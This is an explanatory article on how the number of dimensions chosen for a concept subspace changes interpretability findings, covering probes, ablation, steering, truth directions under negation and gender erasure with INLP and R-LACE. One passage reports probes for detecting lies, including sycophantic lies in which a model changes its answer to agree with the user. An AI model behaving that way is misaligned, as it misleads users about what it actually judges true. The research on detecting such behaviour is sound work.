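# How the chosen dimension of a concept subspace changes interpretability conclusions

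## Directions, subspaces and the operations performed on them

Interpretability researchers often look for concepts, such as grammatical number, truth or refusal, in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They describe a concept either as a single direction in activation space or as a subspace of several dimensions. They usually choose the number of dimensions themselves, and that choice can determine the result. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer networks on two tasks that require keeping a running state. Deleting the one direction from which a classifier could read that state lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting a larger subspace for the same variable, with up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, removed between 78% and 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting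 random subspaces of the same size removed less than 4%.

### Activations and subspaces

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, the model holds a vector of numbers called the activation, h, whose length is the width d. In Jiang's study, the small networks have a width of 128 and two of the pretrained models have a width of 768.

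In a transformer, researchers usually take activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output back through another linear map. One could therefore rotate the whole space, and rotate the weight matrices to match, without changing any output. So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 57th, to mean anything by itself, and researchers look for directions that combine coordinates.

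The same linear structure lets layers keep different information in different subspaces. An attention head, which moves information between token positions, often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions of a residual stream that may have thousands. *Talking Heads* describes a three-dimensional channel between layers of GPT-2.

A direction is a vector u of length one. The dot product u·h measures how far the activation h extends along u, and the multiples of u form a line, a one-dimensional subspace. If none of k directions is a linear combination of the others, their linear combinations form a subspace of dimension k, also called its rank. The arithmetic is easiest when the k directions are perpendicular to one another. They then form an orthonormal basis and can be stacked as the columns of a d × k matrix U. Many bases describe the same subspace, and it does not matter which one a researcher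 uses.

The width d is a property of the model, whereas the rank k is part of someone's description of a concept in that model. When people call a representation "one-dimensional", they mean that k = 1.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Treating a direction as a concept goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for individual words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by nearly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to "queen". With their best vectors, this method gave the correct answer to almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, which was impressive for the time but showed that the pattern was far from universal. Lee, Canby and colleagues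 (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a later set of embeddings, GloVe, had a reported accuracy of 75% on one kind of analogy test but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from words to everything a network represents internally. Its popular wording, from 2022, is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples count against the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the linear features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the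 hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

"Linear representation" has several meanings. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three: the differences between matched pairs lie in a common one-dimensional subspace, a linear classifier can measure the concept, or adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify its model, layer, feature and dataset, and one of their examples shows why the definition of the feature matters. In networks of the same kind trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when researchers changed the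 labels to "my stone" and "your stone".

A linear representation need not be one-dimensional, although the 2022 wording suggests that it must be. Olah, who helped write that wording, conceded in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it conflated two claims. Under Olah's revised definition, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, and a feature that needs a plane can meet both conditions. In the standard example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some models arrange the days of the week on a circle. Lee and colleagues count that circle against the strong hypothesis, but it need not count against linearity under Olah's definition.

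### Estimating a direction or a subspace

To find a direction, a researcher collects activations from inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it. The simplest estimate is the mean of the first group minus the mean of the second, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The main alternative is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the score w·h + b to predict whether the concept is present in an activation h. The probe's weight vector w, rescaled to length one, gives the direction.

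These two estimates can point in noticeably different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains that a probe is fitted to separate the groups well, so if another feature overlaps with the concept, the best boundary tilts to reduce the interference. With unlimited data and the same spread in both groups, logistic regression (the usual linear probe) gives the direction Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. Suppose v = (1, 0) and an unrelated feature adds variation along (1, 1), so that each coordinate has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Then Σ⁻¹v = (2/3, −1/3), which is about 27 degrees away from v.

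In the same paper, the two kinds of probe classified true and false statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects when added to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model. With directions estimated from statements about cities, the difference of means moved the model's true-or-false output on false statements 77% of the way to its output on true ones, while the logistic-regression direction moved it 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 58% and 55%. So even with k = 1, the method used to estimate the direction can matter, at least in some models.

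Researchers usually estimate a concept subspace from contrast vectors, each the difference between the representations of two matched inputs. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used ten such differences between 300-dimensional word embeddings, including "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man". The ten were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have several uses and partly because of noise in finite data. The paper therefore applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in descending order. The first component explained most of the variance, far more than the first component of ten random vectors did, and the paper adopted it as the gender direction. It also noted that the gender subspace could in general have more than one dimension.

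Work on language models adopted this method. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applies PCA to differences between activations and keeps the first component. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) keeps k directions, which are either the top k components from PCA or the closely related singular value decomposition, or the centres of k clusters of differences. With one cluster, the centre is the average of all the differences.

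Preprocessing can change the top direction extracted from a set of contrast vectors. For example, the contrast vectors (4, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0) share a component along the first axis. PCA usually begins by subtracting the mean, which removes this shared component and leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the top component is the second axis. Singular value decomposition without the subtraction puts the first axis on top, with 94% of the squared length. Reversing the sign of every other contrast before running PCA, as *Representation Engineering* does for some of its data, also recovers the first axis.

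Class means also provide a subspace when a concept has more than two values. The differences among m class means span at most m − 1 dimensions. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, set the dimension of a concept subspace to the number of values minus one. Under this rule, a two-valued concept always has a one-dimensional subspace. The rule is convenient, but it is based on the number of labels rather than on any measurement of the network.

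### Projection, ablation and steering

Suppose an activation is h = (5, 10, 2), and a researcher has found two directions for a concept, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, 0). These are not perpendicular, so to get an orthonormal basis, the researcher keeps the first as u₁ and subtracts from the second its component along u₁. This leaves (0.64, −0.48, 0), and rescaling it to length one gives u₂ = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The matrix U has the single column u₁ at k = 1 and the columns u₁ and u₂ at k = 2.

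The projection UUᵀh is the part of h that lies inside the subspace. Multiplying h by Uᵀ gives its coordinates along the basis directions, and multiplying those coordinates by U turns them back into a vector. Here u₁·h = 3 + 8 = 11, so at k = 1 the projection is 11u₁. The second coordinate is u₂·h = 4 − 6 = −2, so at k = 2 the projection is 11u₁ − 2u₂.

Ablation subtracts the projection from h while the model runs, leaving h − UUᵀh. Steering adds a chosen vector v to give h + αv, where α sets the strength. At k = 1, v can only be u₁ or −u₁, while at k = 2 it can be any unit vector in the plane, such as 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ = (1, 0, 0).

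| Operation on h = (5, 10, 2) | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, UUᵀh | (6.6, 8.8, 0) | (5, 10, 0) |
| Ablation, h − UUᵀh | (−1.6, 1.2, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Steering, h + αv with α = 5 | (8, 14, 2) | (10, 10, 2) |

Rank-one ablation removes 121 of the 129 units of squared length in h, but it can still leave information about the concept. A second activation, g = (2.2, −0.4, 2), comes from an input where the concept has the opposite value. Rank-one ablation turns g into (1.6, −1.2, 2) and h into (−1.6, 1.2, 2), which a newly trained probe could tell apart. Rank-two ablation turns both into (0, 0, 2), so no probe could distinguish them.

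Researchers use the same formula at any rank. *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for hierarchical structure in language models, combined a five-dimensional subspace for distance with a single direction for depth, orthonormalised the set, and subtracted the projection. It compared the resulting damage with the damage from removing random subspaces of the same rank. This control matters because deleting many arbitrary directions can also hurt a model.

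Steering by adding the same vector v to every activation preserves the differences between activations, so a refitted probe could read the concept at that layer as well as before. The rank of the subspace can also differ from the number of vectors added. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) estimates a k-dimensional subspace in which one class of activations has large norm and the others have small norm, then projects the displacement of that class onto it to produce a single steering vector.

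All these formulas use the ordinary dot product to define which vectors are perpendicular. Park and colleagues show that training does not determine this choice, because applying an invertible linear map to the word vectors and a compensating map to the final-layer activations leaves every output probability unchanged. Such a map can change which vectors are perpendicular. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are not perpendicular. Park and colleagues propose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

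### Necessity, entanglement and steerability

Researchers use these operations to support three kinds of conclusion. One concerns whether a model needs a concept to do a task. To test this, researchers usually ablate the concept's direction or subspace and measure how much accuracy falls. A probe cannot settle the question because, as Lee and colleagues stress, an activation can contain information that later layers don't use. Ablation is meant to test whether the model uses the information, but it can do so only if the chosen subspace is large enough to remove the concept.

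Two concepts are entangled if the subspace for one also carries the other, or if removing one damages the other. Some overlap is expected under the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises. It holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Whether a particular pair appears entangled can also depend on the rank of the subspaces. For example, two concepts with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) look entirely separate at rank 1. If each subspace gains a second direction and both then contain (0, 1, 0), the two planes share a line.

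A behaviour is steerable if adding a vector can reliably bring it out or suppress it. Success with one vector shows that one direction was enough for that behaviour in that model. A failure shows much less, because the researcher has tested only one line in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a different direction, or several together, might have worked.

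## What it means for a concept to have more than one dimension

The claim that a concept has k dimensions can mean at least five things. The number k can be the dimension of the shape that the concept's values form in activation space, the number of directions that account for most of the variance, or the number of directions needed to read the concept, to erase it, or to control it. Papers often call one of these numbers "the dimension" of the concept, but they can differ even in a very small example.

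Suppose a network represents the four seasons in the first two of three coordinates, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The third coordinate is 3 or −3 at random, independently of the season.

| What one counts | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the values | 1 or 2 | One angle locates a season on the circle, but the circle lies in a plane |
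| Directions with most of the variance | 1 | The third coordinate has 90% of the variance and no information about the season |
| Directions for reading | 1 | The scores along (2, 1, 0) are 2, 1, −2 and −1, which are all different |
| Directions for erasing | 2 | After removal of (2, 1, 0), the scores along (−1, 2, 0) still differ: −1, 2, 1 and −2 |
| Directions for control | 1 or 2 | One direction turns spring into autumn, but reaching every season takes two |

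Noise would change some of these entries. The two closest seasons are 0.45 apart along the single reading direction, scaled to length one, but 1.41 apart in the plane. A probe would therefore do better on noisy activations with two directions.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a similar spread of numbers in real models for one concept, whether an answer is correct. They studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At the layer where probes worked best, the activations had an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12, which is roughly the number of independent ways a point can move without leaving the cloud of data. This dimension describes all the variation in the cloud, including variation unrelated to correctness.

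Probes did best inside a subspace of 2 to 8 directions, chosen for their covariance with the labels. In GPT-2, the AUC was 0.72 with one direction, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance is 0.5. A linear probe for a two-valued concept has only one weight vector, however many dimensions the subspace has, so "2 to 8" is the best size of the space in which to search for a single direction. A few extra dimensions can help training find a better direction, for example one that cancels an unrelated feature. With a limited number of labelled examples, many extra dimensions mostly let the probe fit noise.

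Cho and colleagues found that removing one direction brought the AUC down to about 0.5 in all five models they tested, and that adding one direction to the activations of Qwen2-7B shifted its error rate by up to 9.1 percentage points. They point out that neither result limits how many dimensions the model uses, because steering tests only one direction, and removing one well-chosen direction is always enough to stop linear probes from detecting a two-valued concept. To get a causal count, they looked for subspaces where swapping the contents between a correct and an incorrect answer flipped the prediction. The best subspaces had between 1 and 5 dimensions across five models, each tested at one layer.

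### The C − 1 bound and the linear subspace hypothesis

The class means of a concept with C values span at most C − 1 dimensions because two points always lie on a line, three in a plane, and so on. Suppose a concept has three values, which make up shares π₁, π₂ and π₃ of the data, and let δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ be the differences between each class mean and the overall mean. The overall mean is the weighted average of the class means, so π₁δ₁ + π₂δ₂ + π₃δ₃ = 0. Each difference is therefore a combination of the other two, and together they span at most two dimensions. The same argument works for any C.

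The means can span fewer dimensions than the bound allows. Four seasons could span three dimensions but span only two in the example above, and seven days on a circle span two of a possible six. The bound also applies only to the means. Suppose one value of a concept always gives an activation of 0, while the other gives 1 or −1 equally often. Both means are 0, so no direction separates them, but the absolute value of the activation still distinguishes the two values.

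The linear subspace hypothesis makes the stronger claim that some linear subspace contains all of a model's information about a concept. Guerner and colleagues turn this into four conditions. Two apply to the subspace, which should contain all the information about the concept and no other information. The other two apply to the rest of the activation, which should contain no information about the concept and preserve all the other information.

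Correlations in the data make these conditions hard to test. In a toy example from the same paper, one coordinate encodes which verb comes next and another encodes its grammatical number, singular or plural. The verb is "go" in 70% of cases, always singular, and "walk" in the other 30%, always plural. Removing the number coordinate therefore leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb determines the number. A researcher who required zero remaining information would have to remove the verb coordinate as well, and would report two dimensions for a concept that has one. Guerner and colleagues avoid this by randomly pairing the concept part of one activation with the remainder of another, which breaks the correlation, before measuring the information.

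By this measure, a one-dimensional subspace held a large share of the information about the grammatical number of English verbs. Changing the activation within it also controlled the grammatical number of the generated word in two language models. The same approach did not control grammatical gender in French. The choice of C, which is how many values a concept can take, is not obvious either. Guerner and colleagues list three values for grammatical number (singular, plural and not applicable), which would allow two dimensions, but they use a one-dimensional subspace, which matches the rule only if singular and plural are the only values.

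### Circular days and months

A two-dimensional representation can be one feature or two, since any two unrelated directions can be combined and called a two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, offers a definition of a multi-dimensional feature that excludes such combinations.

In this definition, a feature is a function that assigns a vector to each input in some set. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two groups, a and b, in one of two ways:

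- The groups are statistically independent, which makes the feature separable. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The feature is a mixture. On some inputs only a varies while b stays at zero, and these inputs do not overlap with the others. The paper's example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has an axis of its own and only one is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent coordinates or separate out a large part with fewer dimensions. A circle is irreducible because it can't be split in either way. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to at most two possibilities, however the axes are rotated, so the coordinates are never independent. A straight line also passes through at most two points of a circle, so no large part of the circle is one-dimensional.

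Real activations do not meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how nearly a feature could be split. They found candidates with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked between 9th and 28th for irreducibility, and each arranged its values in order around a circle. The circle usually lay in the second and third principal components because the first was an "intensity" that set the radius, so keeping only the first component would have lost the order of the days.

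To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, even though it has the circles too. In the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle, at the token that named the day or month. They then replaced the circular coordinates with those of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. When they placed the point at other distances from the circle's centre, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

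So a plane is enough to specify the day named in the prompt, but that doesn't show that these models find the answer by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found the circles in Llama-3.1-8B but concluded that this model uses ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 around layer 18 and converts 14 to February in later layers. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from month prompts into addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The best subspaces for this copying had 8 dimensions for days and months and 16 for hours and plain addition. Those were the largest sizes they tried, so the true numbers could be higher. The same model can therefore represent a month in two dimensions at the word that names it and in a larger subspace at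 the position where it does the calculation.

### Truth and negation

Truth, like the days of the week, can take more than one dimension to represent, even though it has only two values. One direction separates the mean of true statements from the mean of false ones, and early probes told the two apart well. But Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". *Truth is universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), explained this with a second direction. In several LLaMA and Gemma models, true and false affirmative statements separate along one direction and negated statements along another, and together these directions span a plane. The paper describes that plane with a general truth direction, which works for all statements, and a polarity-sensitive direction, which reverses under negation.

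A small calculation shows how the failure comes about. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else, the activation is

h = τg + τp·s,

where g is the general direction and s the polarity-sensitive one. They are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.5. Affirmative statements have the activation τ(g + s), so a difference of means fitted on them points along g + s. This direction gives affirmative statements a score of τ(1 + 2.25) = 3.25τ. Negated statements have the activation τ(g − s), and their score is τ(1 − 2.25) = −1.25τ. The probe ranks every one of them the wrong way round.

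| Statement | Activation | Score along g + s | Score along g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | g + s | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −g − s | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | g − s | −1.25 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −g + s | 1.25 | −1 |

With labelled statements of both kinds, a researcher can estimate g + s and g − s separately. Half their sum is g, and half their difference is s. The direction g then gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1. The two-dimensional analysis therefore produces a one-dimensional probe for truth, although describing all four kinds of statement still requires the plane.

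Adding a few negated statements to the training data may not be enough to find g. If 80% of the statements are affirmative, with true and false equally common in each group, the difference of means points along g + 0.6s. Negated statements then score −0.35τ, which still has the wrong sign. The sign is correct only when the affirmative share is below about 72%.

Measurements on a real model come close to this example. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, compared with −1.25/3.25 = −0.38 in the example, so s would be about 1.56 times as long as g. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.0 for the general direction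 on both affirmative and negated statements in the much larger Qwen3-32B.

Vicidomini also pooled the differences between matched true and false statements from both polarities and took the top direction from a singular value decomposition. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. This is expected from the example, where s accounts for 69% of the squared length of the differences. A researcher who kept only the top direction and called it "truth" would have chosen one that reverses under negation, and would have needed k = 2 to include the general direction.

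### When the second truth direction appears

In the example, a probe fitted on affirmative statements inverts only because s is longer than g. If the two had equal lengths, the probe would score every negated statement at zero, and if s were shorter, it would transfer correctly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the relative strength of the two directions varies by layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 33%. By layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, and in the middle layers the probes transferred.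 Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth.

The result also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues suggest that more capable models represent truth more consistently. That may be right, but they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success and used only one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues saw both inversion and transfer within one model, so some of the difference between models could come from the choice of layer.

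Results in *Represented but misread* (2026) suggest that the polarity-sensitive direction might represent whether the city and country in a statement belong together. In two base models (models without further training to follow instructions), OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements separated negated ones with the wrong sign. The paper attributes this to the probe's direction encoding whether the city and country match, regardless of the "not". The term τp in the example behaves the same way, since it is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". On this reading, the plane has one direction for whether the city and country match and another for whether the whole statement is true. It would also make sense for the second direction to become prominent in later layers, since the model must first combine the match with the negation.

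If half the statements are negated, match and truth are statistically independent, so the plane is separable under the definition from Engels and colleagues, unlike the circle of weekdays. If all the statements are affirmative, match and truth always agree, so no amount of such data could reveal a second direction. When Vicidomini used only affirmative statements about well-known facts, adding a second direction did not help, with an AUC of 0.938 for one direction and 0.931 for two.

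### Redundant copies and mixtures of contexts

A concept can also appear to have several dimensions because the network stores the same variable more than once. Suppose the activation is (τ + ε₁, τ + ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise. A probe can read τ from either coordinate, even after someone deletes the other. But the class means differ by (2, 2), a single direction. Deleting that direction leaves only a multiple of ε₁ − ε₂, which contains no information about τ.

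An experiment can find several directions that classify a concept even if the concept has only one dimension. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on many kinds of true and false statements and lies in Llama-3.3-70B, removed its direction, trained another probe on what was left, and so on. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each classified truth well across all the domains. A single difference between the mean activations for true and false statements would produce the same pattern if it extended partly along each of the five directions, because removing one probe's direction can leave part of the difference for the next probe to find. Similar caution applies to *From Directions to Cones*, in which Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found five-dimensional truth cones in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, because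 several directions that all flip the same yes-or-no answer may be several ways to change one variable.

In a mixture of contexts, the concept has one dimension in each context, but its direction changes between them. Holding the context fixed should reduce the number of dimensions to one, as it did for affirmative statements in Vicidomini's experiment, but it would not do so for the circle of weekdays. Vicidomini also compared a single direction with a probe that could use the whole activation. The single direction's AUC was 0.05 lower on well-known facts, 0.06 lower on more obscure facts, and 0.20 lower on a mixture of the obscure facts and TruthfulQA. Vicidomini attributes the larger gap on the mixture largely to the truth direction changing with the type of material.

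Other researchers have found similar changes between datasets. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, another dataset of correct and incorrect answers, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets were almost perpendicular. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that truth probes transferred well to short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier.

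Contexts can share a direction even when a probe trained on one transfers poorly to another. In the worked example, g + s fails on negated statements even though g works on both affirmative and negated ones. Ying and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them.

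The number of dimensions truth appears to have can depend on the token at which activations are measured. Vicidomini measured them at a full stop after each statement, so that true and false versions ended in the same token. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the average gap between the whole-activation probe and the single direction shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini concludes that truth looked almost one-dimensional in this case because the single direction was detecting the identity of the answer word.

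## How many directions must be removed to erase a concept

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions in word embeddings. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, removed a single direction from the same kind of embeddings and found that linear probes could no longer detect gender. The two studies used the same labelled words but differed in how they chose the directions.

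### Removing a gender subspace

Much of the early work on erasure concerned gender, because word embeddings had picked up stereotypes along with meanings. In embeddings trained on Google News, "nurse" and "receptionist" leaned towards "she", while "captain" and "architect" leaned towards "he". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove such associations while keeping "queen" female. Their method has three steps:

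1. Estimate a gender subspace from ten pairs such as "she" and "he", and keep its top k directions. They kept one.
2. For every word that ought to be neutral, subtract the projection onto the subspace and rescale the vector to length one.
3. For each gendered pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", make the two vectors identical outside the subspace and opposite within it.

Afterwards, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

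Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the stereotyping remained after the gender direction was removed. They took the words that had been most strongly associated with "he" or "she" and tried to recover those associations from the debiased vectors. Clustering 1,000 of these words without labels produced two groups that matched the original associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original association correctly for about 88.9% of 4,000 others. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which carried the same stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

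A larger k would not have helped much. When Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed all ten pair differences, a linear classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) reported no significant drop in accuracy for any k from 1 to 10. These results don't quite agree, since ten components of ten differences should span nearly the same subspace as the differences themselves. But both suggest that explicit pairs like "she" and "he" are a poor guide to how stereotyped words differ.

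### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* lets a classifier find the directions instead. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats a short loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Take the classifier's weight vector, or the span of its weight vectors if the concept has more than two values.
3. Subtract from every activation its projection onto that direction or span.
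4. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so for a two-valued concept, n rounds remove n dimensions.

On GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier could at first tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy. After ten rounds its accuracy was 54.4%, far below the 80.7% measured after removing the ten hand-picked directions. After 35 rounds it was 49.3%, which is chance. For activations from BERT, an early transformer language model, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers.

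In the GloVe experiment, the researchers labelled words by their projection onto "he" minus "she", so the labels came from one direction. The later classifiers must therefore have been using features that correlate with the label, not additional parts of it, much as "receptionist" goes along with "nurse". The number of rounds should not be read as the dimension of gender.

### One direction instead of a hundred

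R-LACE, the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. For classification, it turned out not to be. INLP asks which direction is best for reading the concept and then removes it. R-LACE asks directly for the removal that leaves the best possible reader worst off:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(y, θᵀPx)

Here x is an activation, y its label, θ the weight vector of a probe, ℓ the probe's loss, and P a projection that removes k directions. The researcher chooses k in advance, and training then alternates between the two sides:

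1. Hold P fixed and adjust θ to lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and adjust P to raise the loss.
3. Move P back to the nearest matrix in an allowed set, and repeat.

The allowed set includes blends of projections as well as true projections, which makes the optimisation easier. In practice, the result was close to a true projection.

On GloVe, removing one direction in this way brought a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested BERT activations for short biographies, each labelled with a gender and a profession. Always guessing the more common gender would give 53.5% accuracy.

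| Directions removed from BERT | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| 1, by INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100, by INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| 1, by R-LACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| 100, by R-LACE | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Removing one direction with R-LACE hid gender from linear probes of BERT, and removing 100 lowered profession accuracy by less than two points. INLP removed about a hundred directions to erase gender and lowered profession accuracy by seven points. INLP's larger loss therefore had more to do with which directions it removed than with how many. The R-LACE results undermine two conclusions that a reader might draw from INLP alone: that gender takes up about a hundred dimensions in BERT, and that it is entangled with profession.

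An informal experiment with GPT-2 produced the same puzzle. The experimenter trained a linear classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations halfway through the model's 48 layers. Removing the classifier's direction lowered the accuracy of a new classifier only from 95% to 90% and hardly changed the model's output. The model's use of gender changed only after the experimenter removed more than five such directions. Yet removing a single direction found by R-LACE lowered accuracy to about 50%, and the model then sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The R-LACE direction and the original classifier's direction had a cosine of 0.6, so they overlapped but were clearly different. Repeating the experiment with left-wing and right-wing politics gave the same result.

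According to the experimenter's corrected explanation, the classifier found the direction along which the two groups separate most cleanly, and R-LACE found the direction along which they differ most. This matches an explanation that Haghighatkhah and colleagues had worked out for word embeddings. The experimenter had first reported the two directions in reverse after swapping the titles of two plots.

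### Why the best direction for reading is the wrong one to remove

Suppose two equally common classes have mean activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its mean difference divided by its variance, so it relies mostly on the less noisy second coordinate. Its direction is (1, 100), and it is almost never wrong.

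Removing (1, 100) leaves only the perpendicular direction (100, −1), which is nearly the first axis. The class means along it are 0.99 and −0.99, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.00, so a refitted probe is right about 84% of the time. The first coordinate also carried information about the class before the removal, but the classifier gave it little weight.

Removing the direction (1, 1), which joins the two class means, leaves only the difference between the coordinates. Both classes then have a mean of 0 and the same variance, so a refitted probe gets 50% accuracy. INLP would need a second round to reach 50%, and that round would delete the whole two-dimensional space. Using INLP would therefore give a count of two dimensions for a concept that can be erased by removing one well-chosen direction.

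How slowly INLP shrinks the gap between the class means depends on the angle θ between the classifier's direction and the mean difference. One round leaves a fraction sin θ of the gap. In the example, θ is about 44 degrees, so 70% of the gap remains after one round. If the angle were 80 degrees in every round, 59% would remain after 35 rounds.

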